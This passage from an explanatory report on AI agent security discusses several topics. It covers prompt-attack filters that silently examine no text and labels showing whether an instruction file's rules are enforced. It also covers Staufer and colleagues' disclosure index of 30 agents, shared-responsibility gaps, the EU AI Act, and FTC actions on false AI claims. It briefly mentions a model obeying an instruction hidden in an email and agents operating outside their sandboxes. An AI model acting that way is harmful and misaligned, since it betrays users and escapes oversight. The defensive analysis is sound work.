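The warning would deal with the Bedrock case, where a prompt-attack filter examines nothing because the developer left out the tags. Software can detect this without judging any text, by counting the characters each filter received. If the shop's filter is on but has received no email text for a day in which the assistant retrieved 40 emails, something is wrong. A warning on the first such request would be even better, since the developer is probably still working on the code.

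An editor could label each line of an instruction file with what enforces it, if anything. The labels could build on Hong and colleagues' distinction between symbolic guardrails and neural ones, which rely on a trained model's judgement. For example, the editor could mark "never publish this package" as "enforced by a permission rule", and "never put customer secrets in logs" as "advice to the model" or "checked by a model".

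Labeling rules correctly would be difficult. When Yan had a language model match written security rules with Claude Code's controls, reviewers confirmed only about 35% of its matches. An editor that relied on such a model would often label a rule as enforced when it wasn't, which is worse than having no label. It would be safer to label each rule as advice until the developer links it to a particular control and that control passes a test.

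The developer studies described earlier give only indirect evidence on whether these measures work. The change to cURL's dangerous setting was a software fix, not an experiment with users. The password experiments support reminders in general, but a reminder before the work begins differs from a warning after a mistake. None of the studies tested a warning about an idle filter or a label on unenforced rules.

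Labels could also make developers less careful. In Yan's experiment with 113 users, those who set their own permission rules let through the most unrequested actions. Similarly, developers who see five rules labeled "advice" and a sixth labeled "enforced" might stop questioning the sixth. A trial could test this by showing developers the same configuration with and without labels and asking which actions would go through.

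### What the makers of agents disclose

A developer who builds on someone else's agent depends on what its maker publishes. Staufer and colleagues examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio, as it stood at the end of 2025.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| Sandboxing or a similar form of isolation documented | 9 |
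| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Capability benchmark results reported | 9 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, and not just its underlying model | 4 |

The index has eight safety entries for each agent, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight. Products for building business agents had the highest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

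An agent listed under "No guardrails documented" may still have guardrails. The researchers read documents and tried some demonstrations but didn't test any controls, and they recorded "none found" separately from "none". They gave the makers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 agents' makers sent substantive comments. The figures are also almost a year old, and some makers have probably published more since.

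A customer can't rely on a guarantee that the maker hasn't stated. The shortage of reports on the agents themselves matters because a test of the underlying model can't show what happens once that model has tools. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat test might still obey an instruction hidden in an email. Staufer and colleagues suggest that selective disclosure is a weak form of "safety-washing", in which makers publish broad principles but withhold the results readers need to judge the risk.

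### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers commonly use what they call a shared-responsibility model, in which the provider protects the service and the customer protects what it builds on the service. AI products often have a similar division of security duties, even if nobody has written it down. Under AWS's guidance for agents, AWS supplies the prompt-attack filter, and customers are responsible for switching it on, cleaning up inputs in their own code, and testing every release with harmful and harmless prompts.

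Such a division is reasonable, because only the shop knows what a normal refund looks like. It can fail when each side expects the other to do a task, or when the side with the duty lacks the means to carry it out. For the shop's filter, the gaps might be these:

| Task | Who can do it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect attacks in the text received | Filter vendor | The shop takes this to include text it never sends |
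| Send emails and order notes to the filter | Shop | The shop believes the vendor collects them |
| Retest after a filter update | Shop, if the vendor announces the update | The vendor says nothing, so the old results look current |
| Withhold answers while the filter is down | Shop | The shop expects the vendor to block them |
| Limit the damage from a missed attack | Shop | Each side treats the filter as the limit |

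Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents tend to have built-in guardrails, whereas platforms for building agents generally offer them as optional modules. They describe an agent built on HubSpot as a joint product. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer has no way to inspect the underlying model. HubSpot also selects the model automatically, so if a guarantee becomes void when the model changes, the customer may find it hard to know when that has happened.

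The penetration tests found such a gap, where one development team had left safeguards to its users. A better responsibility statement would name each task, who does it, and how the other party can check. "Customers are responsible for configuring guardrails" does none of this. The shop could act on a statement such as "The filter checks only text that you send to this address, and your dashboard shows how much it received from each source."

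### Legal duties

The European Union will make some of these disclosures compulsory for high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. *Article 13* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition with the amendments of July 2026, requires the provider of such a system to give clear instructions to the organisations that use it. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. These requirements are close to the form's entries for evidence and void conditions. *Article 15*, in the same edition, also requires the instructions to state which accuracy metrics the provider used, and requires the system to resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate it.

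These duties don't apply yet. The amendment the European Union adopted in July starts them on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. In general, a system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

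The shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk, so its developer would have no duty to publish these figures. An accuracy figure can also technically meet the requirement while giving a reader very little information. If 20 of 1,020 messages are attacks, a filter that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

The United States has relied on a more general rule against deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*, independent testing on general-purpose content put its accuracy at 53%. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the model to classify only academic writing but told customers it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful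 Advertising* dates the final order to August 28. Under the order, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it already has competent and reliable evidence for them, and it must keep that evidence.

The order binds only Workado, but a guardrail vendor could easily make the same mistake by testing a filter on English chat messages and advertising the result for every language and route. The FTC also reached a settlement with Evolv Technologies over allegedly false claims about an AI-powered security screening system. In August 2026 it finalised orders that require Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI marketing service (FTC, 2026).

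Holland & Knight (2026) describes the FTC's current policy as a "dual approach". The agency now brings fewer cases over what AI products can do, but it still pursues companies that make false claims about it. A vendor therefore takes more legal risk by exaggerating what a weak filter does than by selling it with an accurate description.

That policy may be widening. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, writes that the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls for agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes. He also expects the FTC to enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made at the White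 House that month, so a company could face legal consequences for breaking a promise that no law required it to make.
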